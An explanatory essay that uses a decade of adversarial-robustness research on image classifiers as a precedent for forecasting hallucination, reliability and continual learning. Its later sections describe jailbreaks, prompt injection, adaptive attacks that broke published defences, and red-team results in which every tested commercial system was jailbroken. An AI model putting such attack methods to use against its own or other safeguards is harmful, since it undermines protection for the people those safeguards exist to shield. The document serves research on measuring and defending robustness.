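# Adversarial robustness as a precedent for forecasting hallucination, reliability and continual learning in AI

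## The forecasting question and the terms it uses

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match people across most intellectual work depend a good deal on how long its present weaknesses last. A *capability gap* is something people can do that current AI systems cannot do, or cannot do dependably. Much of the debate concerns three such gaps in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models sometimes present a false statement as fact, which researchers call *hallucination*. They are unreliable on long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil hours of later work. They also lack *continual learning*, which is lasting improvement from experience after training ends, without the loss of earlier skills. A new employee usually gets better over the first six months, but a language model starts each session with what it had when its training finished,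 plus whatever text it is given.

Some people at the companies that build these models expect the gaps to close soon. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that continual learning was probably easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports. Others strongly disagree. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning and reliability among six basic research problems on which, in its author's view, language models have made no progress. Both camps give technical reasons and also appeal to history, though to different parts of it.

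### Two arguments from the record

The pessimists' precedent comes from image recognition. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone changes slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong: a photograph of a cat, altered too little for a person to notice, comes out labelled "guacamole". *Adversarial robustness* is a model's ability to stay correct when someone searches for inputs that make it fail. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks are bad at this. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has spent years breaking proposed defences, told an audience of AI safety researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress". He offered this as a cautionary tale about their own problem, which was how to stop chatbots from giving dangerous help.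 Extended to the three gaps above, the argument from precedent goes like this:

1. Adversarial robustness stayed open for more than a decade, although researchers put thousands of papers into it and the underlying task (telling a cat from guacamole) is one that a small child can do.
2. Certain features kept it open. Models did well on typical inputs while failures remained all around them, repairs to known failures left others in place, and many claimed solutions fell apart when someone tested them properly.
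3. Hallucination, unreliability on long tasks and the lack of continual learning share those features.
4. So these gaps may stay open for a long time too, even with heavy research.

Carlini did not take the warning that far in the talk. Some researchers are similarly pessimistic on mathematical grounds. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents theoretical results meant to show that hallucination, degraded reasoning and three other faults persist however large the models become. An argument from precedent doesn't require such a proof, only a similarity between the old problem and the new ones.

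Amodei has put the opposite case most memorably. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview of February 2026, suggested to him that even if companies solved continual learning, some further missing piece of human intelligence would then come to light. Amodei replied that machine learning has a history of supposed barriers "dissolving within the big blob of compute". The phrase goes back to a document he wrote in 2017, whose thesis was that clever new methods matter little beside a few plain ingredients: the amount of computation, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working as everything grows, and enough numerical stability to hold the process together. Increasing those ingredients is what people in the field mean by *scaling*. In the same form as before, the argument is:

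1. Critics have repeatedly named things that neural networks could not do for some fundamental reason, such as grasping the meaning of a sentence as well as its grammar, or reasoning.
2. Most of these gaps closed within a few years as companies scaled their models, and few of them needed a method built for that gap alone.
3. Hallucination, unreliability on long tasks and the lack of continual learning are the latest items on the critics' list.
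4. So these gaps will probably close quickly too.

Amodei's own position is less firm than the numbered version. In the same interview, he granted that some barriers are real, including the need for data, and that continual learning might be one. He also thinks models may not need it, because broad training combined with what a model learns from the text in front of it could be enough. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary engineering to deal with hallucination but think continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first "reasoning" models in 2024.

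Carlini (2025) also argues, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, that researchers have a poor record of predicting what language models could never do. He includes himself, having once thought it obvious that a model trained to predict the next word would not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential progress, but he admits he has no idea what, and he recommends very wide margins of error.

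The dispute directly affects forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls whether scaling will be enough "arguably the central disagreement". A view on a single gap can change a whole forecast. For example, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel doubts that human-level AI is close because he thinks continual learning is both necessary and unsolved. The date matters for what people do because safety work that suits a wait of fifty years may be useless if the wait is five, as CeSIA's textbook chapter *Forecasting* points out.

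### Reference classes and base rates

Each argument is a prediction that the present cases will turn out much as a set of past cases did. Forecasters call the set of past cases a *reference class*. The *base rate* is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within that class.

Building costs give an everyday example. Suppose a city's engineers work through the drawings, steel and labour for a new bridge and price it at 100 million pounds. A forecaster who knows nothing about steel can still look up how the costs of earlier bridges compared with their forecasts. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that bridges and tunnels cost on average 33.8% more than planners had forecast, so this forecaster would predict about 134 million. Roads overran by 20.4% on average and railways by 44.7%, so anyone who classes a road bridge with roads would predict about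 120 million. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is even harder when forecasting a new technology.

A record of past cases shows the spread of outcomes as well as the average. For a railway costed in the usual way, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends adding 40% to the estimate if investors will accept a 50% chance of going over budget. About half of comparable projects overran by more than 40%, so investors who want a lower risk have to set aside more.

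The same method can be used to forecast how long something will take and whether it will happen at all. Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He answered that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years, and he could think of no reason to expect better of this team. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The 40% is a base rate for failure, and seven to ten years is a base rate for completion time. The expert already knew both figures when he made his own optimistic guess, but he had not used them.

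Kahneman called reasoning from the details of a project the *inside view* and reasoning from the record of similar projects the *outside view*. An engineer who studies why models hallucinate, and which training methods reduce it, is taking the inside view. Someone who asks whether earlier gaps in AI closed is taking the outside view. Pessimists group hallucination, reliability and continual learning with adversarial robustness, where little of the gap has closed, while optimists group them with the abilities that critics once ruled out and models later acquired.

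Flyvbjerg's method calls for enough past projects to support statistics, and he had records of several hundred forecasts. Nobody forecasting AI has that many. CeSIA suggests averaging three to five historical examples as a starting point, and accepts loosely similar ones, such as the spread of nuclear technology or gene editing. With so few cases, adding or dropping one can change the base rate a lot.

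### When a gap counts as closed

A gap is *closed* when systems meet a stated standard on it. People need to agree on that standard before they can count how many gaps have closed. Douglas's prediction that companies would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" doesn't state one, so two people could look at the same model at the end of 2026 and disagree about whether he had been right.

"Solving hallucination" could mean any of three things, and a forecaster might reasonably give a very different date for each. It could mean that models are useful despite their errors. Carlini considered this more or less settled in 2025, because people already cope with wrong answers on the internet and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. It could also mean that a model states falsehoods no more often than a person does on a particular test. Khoja and Hiscott used SimpleQA, a set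 of short factual questions, on which GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of questions in 2025, while Anthropic's models came close to the human rate without reaching it. Or it could mean that a model never presents a falsehood as fact.

Even a precise standard can leave out what a reader cares about. Khoja and Hiscott use a definition of human-level AI that scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, one of which is long-term memory storage, their term for continual learning. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This forecast is much better than most because anyone can check it. But a model with full marks on nine abilities and slightly more than half marks on continual learning would pass with just over 95%, and many people would still say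 that the gap in continual learning was open.

The standard for adversarial robustness has always been severe. It usually gives an attacker full access to the model and lets them alter any pixel of the image, as long as the changes stay small. Carlini wondered in his talk whether this had been too much to ask, though he added that the field had set itself this problem. He advises people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down now the least impressive demonstration that would change their minds, and to look at the note again in a year or two. The same exercise could also help people who believe that a gap is about to close.

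### Average-case and worst-case performance

Many disagreements about standards are about whether a system has to do well on typical inputs or on the hardest ones. Suppose there are a thousand ways to word each question, and a system answers correctly for 990 of them and wrongly for the other ten. A person who uses whatever wording comes to mind will get a right answer 99% of the time, but a person who wants a wrong answer and keeps trying new wordings will get one on every question. The system's *average-case performance*, or how it does on typical inputs, is 99%, while its *worst-case performance*, or how it does on the hardest inputs anyone can find, is zero.

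Now suppose the engineers reduce the ten bad wordings for each question to one. Average-case performance rises to 99.9%, a tenfold cut in errors that would please ordinary customers. Worst-case performance is still zero, because a patient searcher needs only one bad wording per question. Average-case performance can therefore improve for years without any change in the worst-case figure.

Real systems show gaps almost this wide. In his talk, Carlini attacked a published defence for image classifiers, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary pictures to 5% under attack. The 5% is the model's *robust accuracy*, the share of test items it gets right under a specified attack. This is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might lower it further.

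Carlini argued that the worst case matters even to people without enemies, because testing against an adversary is a good way to measure a system. If someone who is trying to make it fail cannot do so, bad luck will not do it either. But a failure that only a determined search can find may almost never occur in ordinary use. Ordinary use can still produce many failures. If people ask the 99% system a million questions a day, it gives 10,000 wrong answers a day with nobody trying to fool it. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the questions are about. A company that opens its system to the public should also assume that some users will look for wordings that make it fail.

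## Why image classifiers stayed easy to fool for a decade

Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in his field. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and returns a score for each label it has learned, such as "cat" or "truck". Its output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct label and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. It then computes the *gradient*, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The program moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Engineers train nearly all modern AI systems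 with this procedure, called *gradient descent*, which is also the standard way to fool an image classifier.

### How a search finds the errors

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a fixed network give it a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every picture and network they tried. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The changes averaged less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

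Random noise harms image classifiers much less than deliberate alterations do. On handwritten digits, deliberate alterations cut a network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable and accuracy at 51%. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, though stronger random noise never fooled the smaller network. Some altered pictures even fooled networks trained on entirely separate examples.

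Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), noted that simple linear models have the same weakness. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which could explain the weakness. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, three per pixel. If an attacker shifts each value by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction is harmful, the 3,072 effects add up. Random noise pushes some values the harmful way and others the helpful way, so most of its effects cancel out. If the weights are of similar size, the noise's total effect is typically about √3,072, or 55, times a single effect, so the attacker's change does about 55 times as much damage as random noise of the same strength.

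Researchers also needed a rule for what counts as a small change. Without one, an attacker could replace the cat in a picture with a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. Most adopted a rule for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on) with 10,000 pictures set aside for testing. The attacker may change each of a picture's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Resisting these changes doesn't make a classifier safe, because real attackers can also rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the rule as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

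The usual attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Suppose one colour value is 120 and the gradient shows that raising it would increase the loss. The attack raises it to 122, recomputes the gradient and continues in steps of 2 until it reaches 128, the highest value the rule allows. It treats all 3,072 values this way at once, raising some and lowering others, and some change direction along the way.

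The most successful defence puts this attack inside the training process. Researchers call it *adversarial training*. Aleksander Madry and co-authors gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

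θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, δ for the change to the picture, and *L* for the loss on the altered picture. The condition under "max" limits the change in each colour value to 8 steps out of 255. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises a given network's loss the most. In the outer part, the trainer looks for the parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible on average (𝔼). Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a network of useful size, so the training program runs a short attack, often of ten steps, on each training picture and trains the network on the result.

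### Defences that failed under proper testing

Adversarial training worked to a degree. Many other defences did not work at all, although their inventors had published tests in which they did.

Anyone who can train a classifier can also run the gradient attack on it, but many defences made this test unreliable by interfering with the gradient. For example, an inventor might round off the pixel values before the network processed them. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the pixels, and the attack fails. The inventor then reports high robust accuracy, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

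In 2018 Anish Athalye and co-authors showed how to get around such defences. The attacker runs the defence unchanged, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the step that blocks it. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) compares this to a trick engineers already used to train low-precision networks. If a defence alters the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few principles like these were enough to break most defences.

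An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors tried adaptive attacks on thirteen published defences. They broke eleven completely and two mostly, according to Carlini's slides *Machine learning is becoming less dependable*. Defences were already known to fail this way, and some of the inventors had tried adaptive tests of their own. Schwinn and colleagues add that critics often broke a defence with standard attacks that already existed when it was published.

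The defence that Carlini took from 92% accuracy to 5% in his talk shows how basic the mistakes could be. It had appeared that year at a top computer security conference. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that follows the gradient towards a higher loss should make a classifier less accurate, so the rise should have been a warning, but the inventors had an argument for why it happened. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and the defence failed.

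### The record since 2018

AutoAttack, a test that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, made such mistakes less likely. It runs four attacks with no settings for a defense's inventor to choose. The public leaderboard RobustBench applies it to defended models. The leaderboard's founders report in *RobustBench* that AutoAttack had produced stricter results than the original publications in almost every case. The table lists each year's most robust CIFAR-10 model, using the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it. *Ordinary accuracy* means accuracy on unaltered pictures.

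| Year of model | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| 2025–2026 | no entries | no entries |

For comparison, a network with ordinary training gets 94.78% of the unaltered pictures right and 0.0% under attack.

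Carlini showed a plot of this record in his talk. The results up to 2020 had made him fairly optimistic, because a straight line through them would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke. Instead, he said, the field had plateaued. The best score did barely move from 2020 to 2022, but it has since risen by about seven points. Progress has still been much slower than before. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the two years to 2020 and by about 8 in the next four. The later gains also needed far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, while the best models of 2023 and 2024 also trained on 50 million and 300 million pictures generated by other AI models.

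The model at 73.71% was still in first place when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. A month later, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Two years without a new entry could mean that nobody knows how to do better, or that few people are still trying, since Rando and colleagues say the field's attention has moved to language models.

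Classifiers have done worse on harder image datasets. Bunzel reports top scores under AutoAttack of 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much as on CIFAR-100.

### Whether more computing power would have solved it

Scaling has shrunk many other weaknesses of neural networks, so it is natural to ask whether robustness simply needed more of it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, 233 combinations in all. They then fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of the training set. With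 perfect training pictures it is:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. As *N* and *D* grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero, so a bigger network and more data always help, though by less and less. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

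The formula showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their data, and Bartoldson and colleagues set the record of 73.71% by correcting the balance. But it also implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance on this test would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the little over 10²¹ used for the record model. That many operations would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time.

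People also scored about 90%, which is surprisingly low for pictures that are supposed to look unchanged. Three people classified the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the record model, and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy is 90.46%. Many of their mistakes came from flaws in the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. Some of these were just blurry, but in 39% the attack had drawn something else so clearly that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

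This suggests that the field had been aiming for an impossible score, which makes the plateau look only slightly less bad. With the invalid pictures removed, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points with or without those pictures, so the flawed test explains why nobody could reach 100%, but not why the model trails people.

The human study had only three participants, all members of the research team. The attack searched for images that would fool the network, and a similar search aimed at people might have found different images that fooled them. The figure of 10³⁰ comes from extending a curve far beyond the data, for one family of networks and one training method. It is a forecast about adversarial training as it was in 2024, and a new method would have its own curve. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for better algorithms.

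### Accuracy, robustness and patterns people cannot see

Another explanation is that robustness and accuracy conflict. An invented example shows how they could. Suppose a network has to tell photographs of birds from photographs of bicycles. The object's shape gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a faint texture across the whole picture, invisible to people, gives it 99% of the time. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the network learns to use the texture. An attacker who can change every colour value by 8 can alter the texture but not the shape. A network that resists the attack must therefore ignore the texture, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 99% to 95%, however well it is trained.

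According to Bunzel's summary, Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors argued in 2019 that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary pictures is inherent and not a result of poor training. Bunzel measured the trade-off by comparing all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards with undefended ones. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the defended models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best undefended network, and 7.6 points less accurate than an undefended network of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were 29.5 and 17.5 points. About half of the comparisons between matching designs use a similar network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

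Other researchers dispute that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. One strategy combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and one such model on RobustBench has 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The trade-off also can't fully explain the low scores. The record model classifies 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly but still loses 20 percentage points under attack. If giving up fragile clues were its only problem, it should do nearly as well under attack as on ordinary pictures.

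Andrew Ilyas and co-authors found evidence in 2019 that invisible clues exist in real collections of photographs. Their experiment, simplified, was to alter pictures of birds until a network labelled them "bicycle", and vice versa, then train a new network on only the altered pictures with the first network's labels. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did well at labelling unaltered photographs correctly. It could only have learned this from patterns that people don't notice and that distinguish birds from bicycles. Two networks that both learn such patterns will also tend to misclassify the same altered pictures, which would explain the shared errors that Szegedy and colleagues had seen.

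But errors of this kind also occur where there is no hidden texture. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and co-authors trained a network to identify which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lay on. Distance from the centre is enough to determine the answer. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on ten million new points, yet a search could still find points it got wrong. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the boundary a network learns can be right almost everywhere and still be slightly wrong in many places.

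*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the dimension of the set of all pictures that a network confidently labels "cat", which is roughly the number of independent ways to vary such a picture and stay inside the set. Real photographs of a class in CIFAR-10 vary in about 20 ways, but for an ordinary network the set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. It includes huge numbers of pictures that look like static to a person, and it fills the space so fully that any photograph of a dog is very close to some picture the network labels "cat". If this is why networks are easy to fool, more robust networks should have smaller sets, and across 18 networks they did. Even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the 20 or so of real photographs.

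### Seven features that may have kept the problem open

At least seven features of the history above could have kept robustness from being solved. Because they were all present at once, we can't tell for certain from a single case which ones mattered, but comparisons within the record help us judge some of them.

1. The field used a worst-case standard. The evidence for this is the most direct, because researchers can score the same network both ways, and the gap between 94.78% and 0.0% for an ordinary network comes entirely from the choice of standard. The exact limit matters as well. Bunzel reports that the best CIFAR-10 model keeps 87.28% under a milder rule that caps the total change to a picture instead of the change to each value. And the usual rule was partly impossible to satisfy, if Bartoldson and colleagues are right about the 727 invalid pictures.

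2. The opponent could adapt. Several models on RobustBench did well in AutoAttack and then worse against an attack that someone had fitted to them. One fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and another from 75.28% to 73.10%, which cost it first place. An older copy of the RobustBench site explains that adaptive tests take a lot of time and that nobody can standardise them, so a good score is always provisional. For most of the models that rely on plain adversarial training, however, the two figures are the same or nearly so. Adaptive attackers destroyed the clever tricks, and they don't explain why the honest method has stayed below 75%.

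3. Robustness cost ordinary accuracy. The record model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best undefended network (6.3% against 0.5%), though part of that difference comes from the design of the networks. Any company that adopted it would be accepting those mistakes every day in return for protection against an attack that might never come. This is a good reason for the defence to go unused. It is a weaker reason for the research to stall, because the cost has been shrinking: the average ordinary accuracy of new defended models on CIFAR-10 was 84.56% in 2020 and 91.42% in 2024.

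4. Tests flattered the defences. Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the lack of progress on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, and the broken defences support them. Researchers wasted years on methods that had never worked, and others built on those methods. But the timing is awkward for anyone who thinks this was the main obstacle. The best robust accuracy rose quickly while testing was at its worst, and it slowed down after 2020, when the field had a decent shared test. Bad tests probably explain why thousands of papers contained so few real advances, more than they explain why the best of them stopped at 74%.

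5. Scale brought poor returns. Greater scale did help, and much of the rise since 2020 came from larger training sets. The fitted curve of Bartoldson and colleagues is the only evidence here with a number for how much further scale could go, and on that curve human performance is out of reach at any realistic budget. The curve has the weaknesses that any long extrapolation has. It would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands before money alone could close the gap.

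6. Commercial demand was weak. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the evidence is indirect. Carlini said of the cat and the guacamole, "This is not a real threat." The record holder came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, and the computation behind it was small by industry standards. The rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use for language models puts Llama 7B, a small one that Meta released in 2023, at about 4 × 10²² operations, which is tens of times more. On the other side, attacks on real objects do exist. Carlini's slides include a road sign that a classifier read as a 45 mph speed limit with 86% confidence, and a maker of self-driving cars has every reason to care about that. The field was also hardly short of researchers. What it lacked was a company willing to spend a fortune on the problem, and if the curve in point 5 is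 right, even a fortune would not have been enough.

7. Researchers never agreed on the cause. Salvatore and colleagues still call the origins of adversarial examples "mysterious" in 2026, and Rando and colleagues say that the field has struggled to understand fully why they exist. In February 2026 theorists were still publishing results such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Adversarial training doesn't depend on any of the explanations. It searches for errors and trains them away, and the trainer has no way to know how many are left. It's hard to say whether an agreed cause would have led to a cure, since engineers often fix things that they don't understand. The account that Salvatore and colleagues propose could at least settle part of the question. So far they have shown that small sets and robustness go together. If someone found a way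 to shrink the sets directly, and robust accuracy then rose well past 74%, the case for a missing explanation would be much stronger.

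## Whether scale and money made language models robust

Two of those features, poor returns from scale and weak commercial demand, are hard to judge from image classifiers alone, because no company ever invested heavily in making one robust. Language models come close to testing both, because companies train them with far more computation than any image classifier, sell them to millions of people, and face public embarrassment when the models misbehave.

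Two kinds of attack matter most here. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A *prompt injection* is text that an attacker puts where a model will read it, such as a web page, so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software weaknesses, put prompt injection first among language model risks in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). If classifiers stayed easy to fool for lack of money or computing power, language models should be getting harder to attack.

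Some of them are. But the experiment has a flaw, because the problem changed along with the budget.

### A problem that is harder to define and measure

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argue that robustness problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

An attack on an image classifier succeeded if a small enough change to the image produced a wrong label. Attacks on language models are harder to judge, because "harmful" has no such definition and people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work. The attacker can also use any text, since a model should never give out weapon instructions whatever the user types. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the attacker can change the model itself.

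The problem is harder to solve because gradient attacks, the best tool for finding errors, work badly on text. They change an input in small steps, and there is no small step from one word to the next. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found better attacks than programs did. Adversarial training needs a program that can produce a damaging change to every training example. Programs don't do this well for text, so developers of language models mostly train against known attacks.

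Evaluation is also difficult. Companies update their models without saying so, which makes tests hard to repeat. A fair test also has to measure usefulness, because a model that refused every request would be safe but useless. Researchers usually use another language model, known as a *judge*, to decide which answers were harmful.

Judges are bad at recognising harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models, had people label 6,642 of the answers, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four widely used judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the judges did only slightly better on average. Even on the 41 requests that they handled best, their accuracy was 70%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the paper corrected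 for false alarms. Judges must do better on an ordinary mix of answers, because the sample contained only answers that a fifth judge had marked as harmful and so left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But researchers count the marked answers as successful attacks, so the errors directly affect published success rates.

These errors made models look weaker than they were, but Schwinn and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. Automatic attacks often succeed far less than 100% of the time even against undefended models, so a model can score well because the attack was poor. The researchers also doubt that outsiders will correct misleading scores as they did for image models, since breaking a language model takes much more time and computing power.

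Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with clear answers. A researcher could test only whether a model will produce slurs, which a simple program can detect. Or a company could publish a model that holds a secret key and invite people to extract it, so it would be clear who had succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues admit that a defence which guards a secret key well might do no better in real use, just as image defences that held up against small pixel changes sometimes failed against simple changes of colour. Others reply that the field has moved from toy problems to the real one, which may be true but doesn't help anyone tell whether the work is succeeding.

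### Larger models and longer reasoning

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size by attacking models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on simple tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, bigger models were often harder to fool, but not consistently. When models had to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against a model of about 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model of 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one of 124 million.

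Adversarial training worked much better than increasing model size alone. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation. Combining scale with adversarial training has also helped image classifiers. In 2024, Zeyu Wang and co-authors trained a classifier with about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples and reported 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, well above the best score on the public leaderboard.

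An attacker can also buy more computing power. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power. As an invented example, a defender who uses four times as much might force the attacker to use only twice as much to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that defenders of large enough models could eventually gain the advantage. Their largest models were small by commercial standards, so this is a long extrapolation.

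How much scale helps also depends on the type of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from one family. The largest had strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation, but it was nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to attacks that need little, which a sensible attacker would use instead.

Giving models more computing power while they answer has brought clearer gains. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they reply, and their developers can let them work for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two of OpenAI's models. The attacker controlled part of the input and tried, for example, to make the model answer 42 to a sum with a different answer. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as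 the model reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained it against the attacks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas making image classifiers robust usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary images.

The gain mostly disappeared when the rule was vague. When asked for help with wrongdoing, the models had to decide what counted as forbidden, and attackers kept finding requests that were not clearly against the rules. More reasoning did not reduce the attackers' success. Zaremba and colleagues compare this to a judge, who applies a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot repair a badly written one. They studied OpenAI's own models and describe their evidence as initial.

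Later studies confirmed the effect and found limits to it. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, got the same gains from smaller, openly available models. But longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance from adversarial training. If so, reasoning time can't replace methods such as adversarial training.

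### What an attack costs now

Testers of commercial systems increasingly measure how much effort it takes to break one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with the leading companies, looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a whole range of forbidden requests, and has broken every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's, about 40 times as long.

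The difference seems to come from money and effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Companies had concentrated their defences on biology. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), although Davies recalled that people once expected smarter models to become robust by understanding what an attacker was trying to do.

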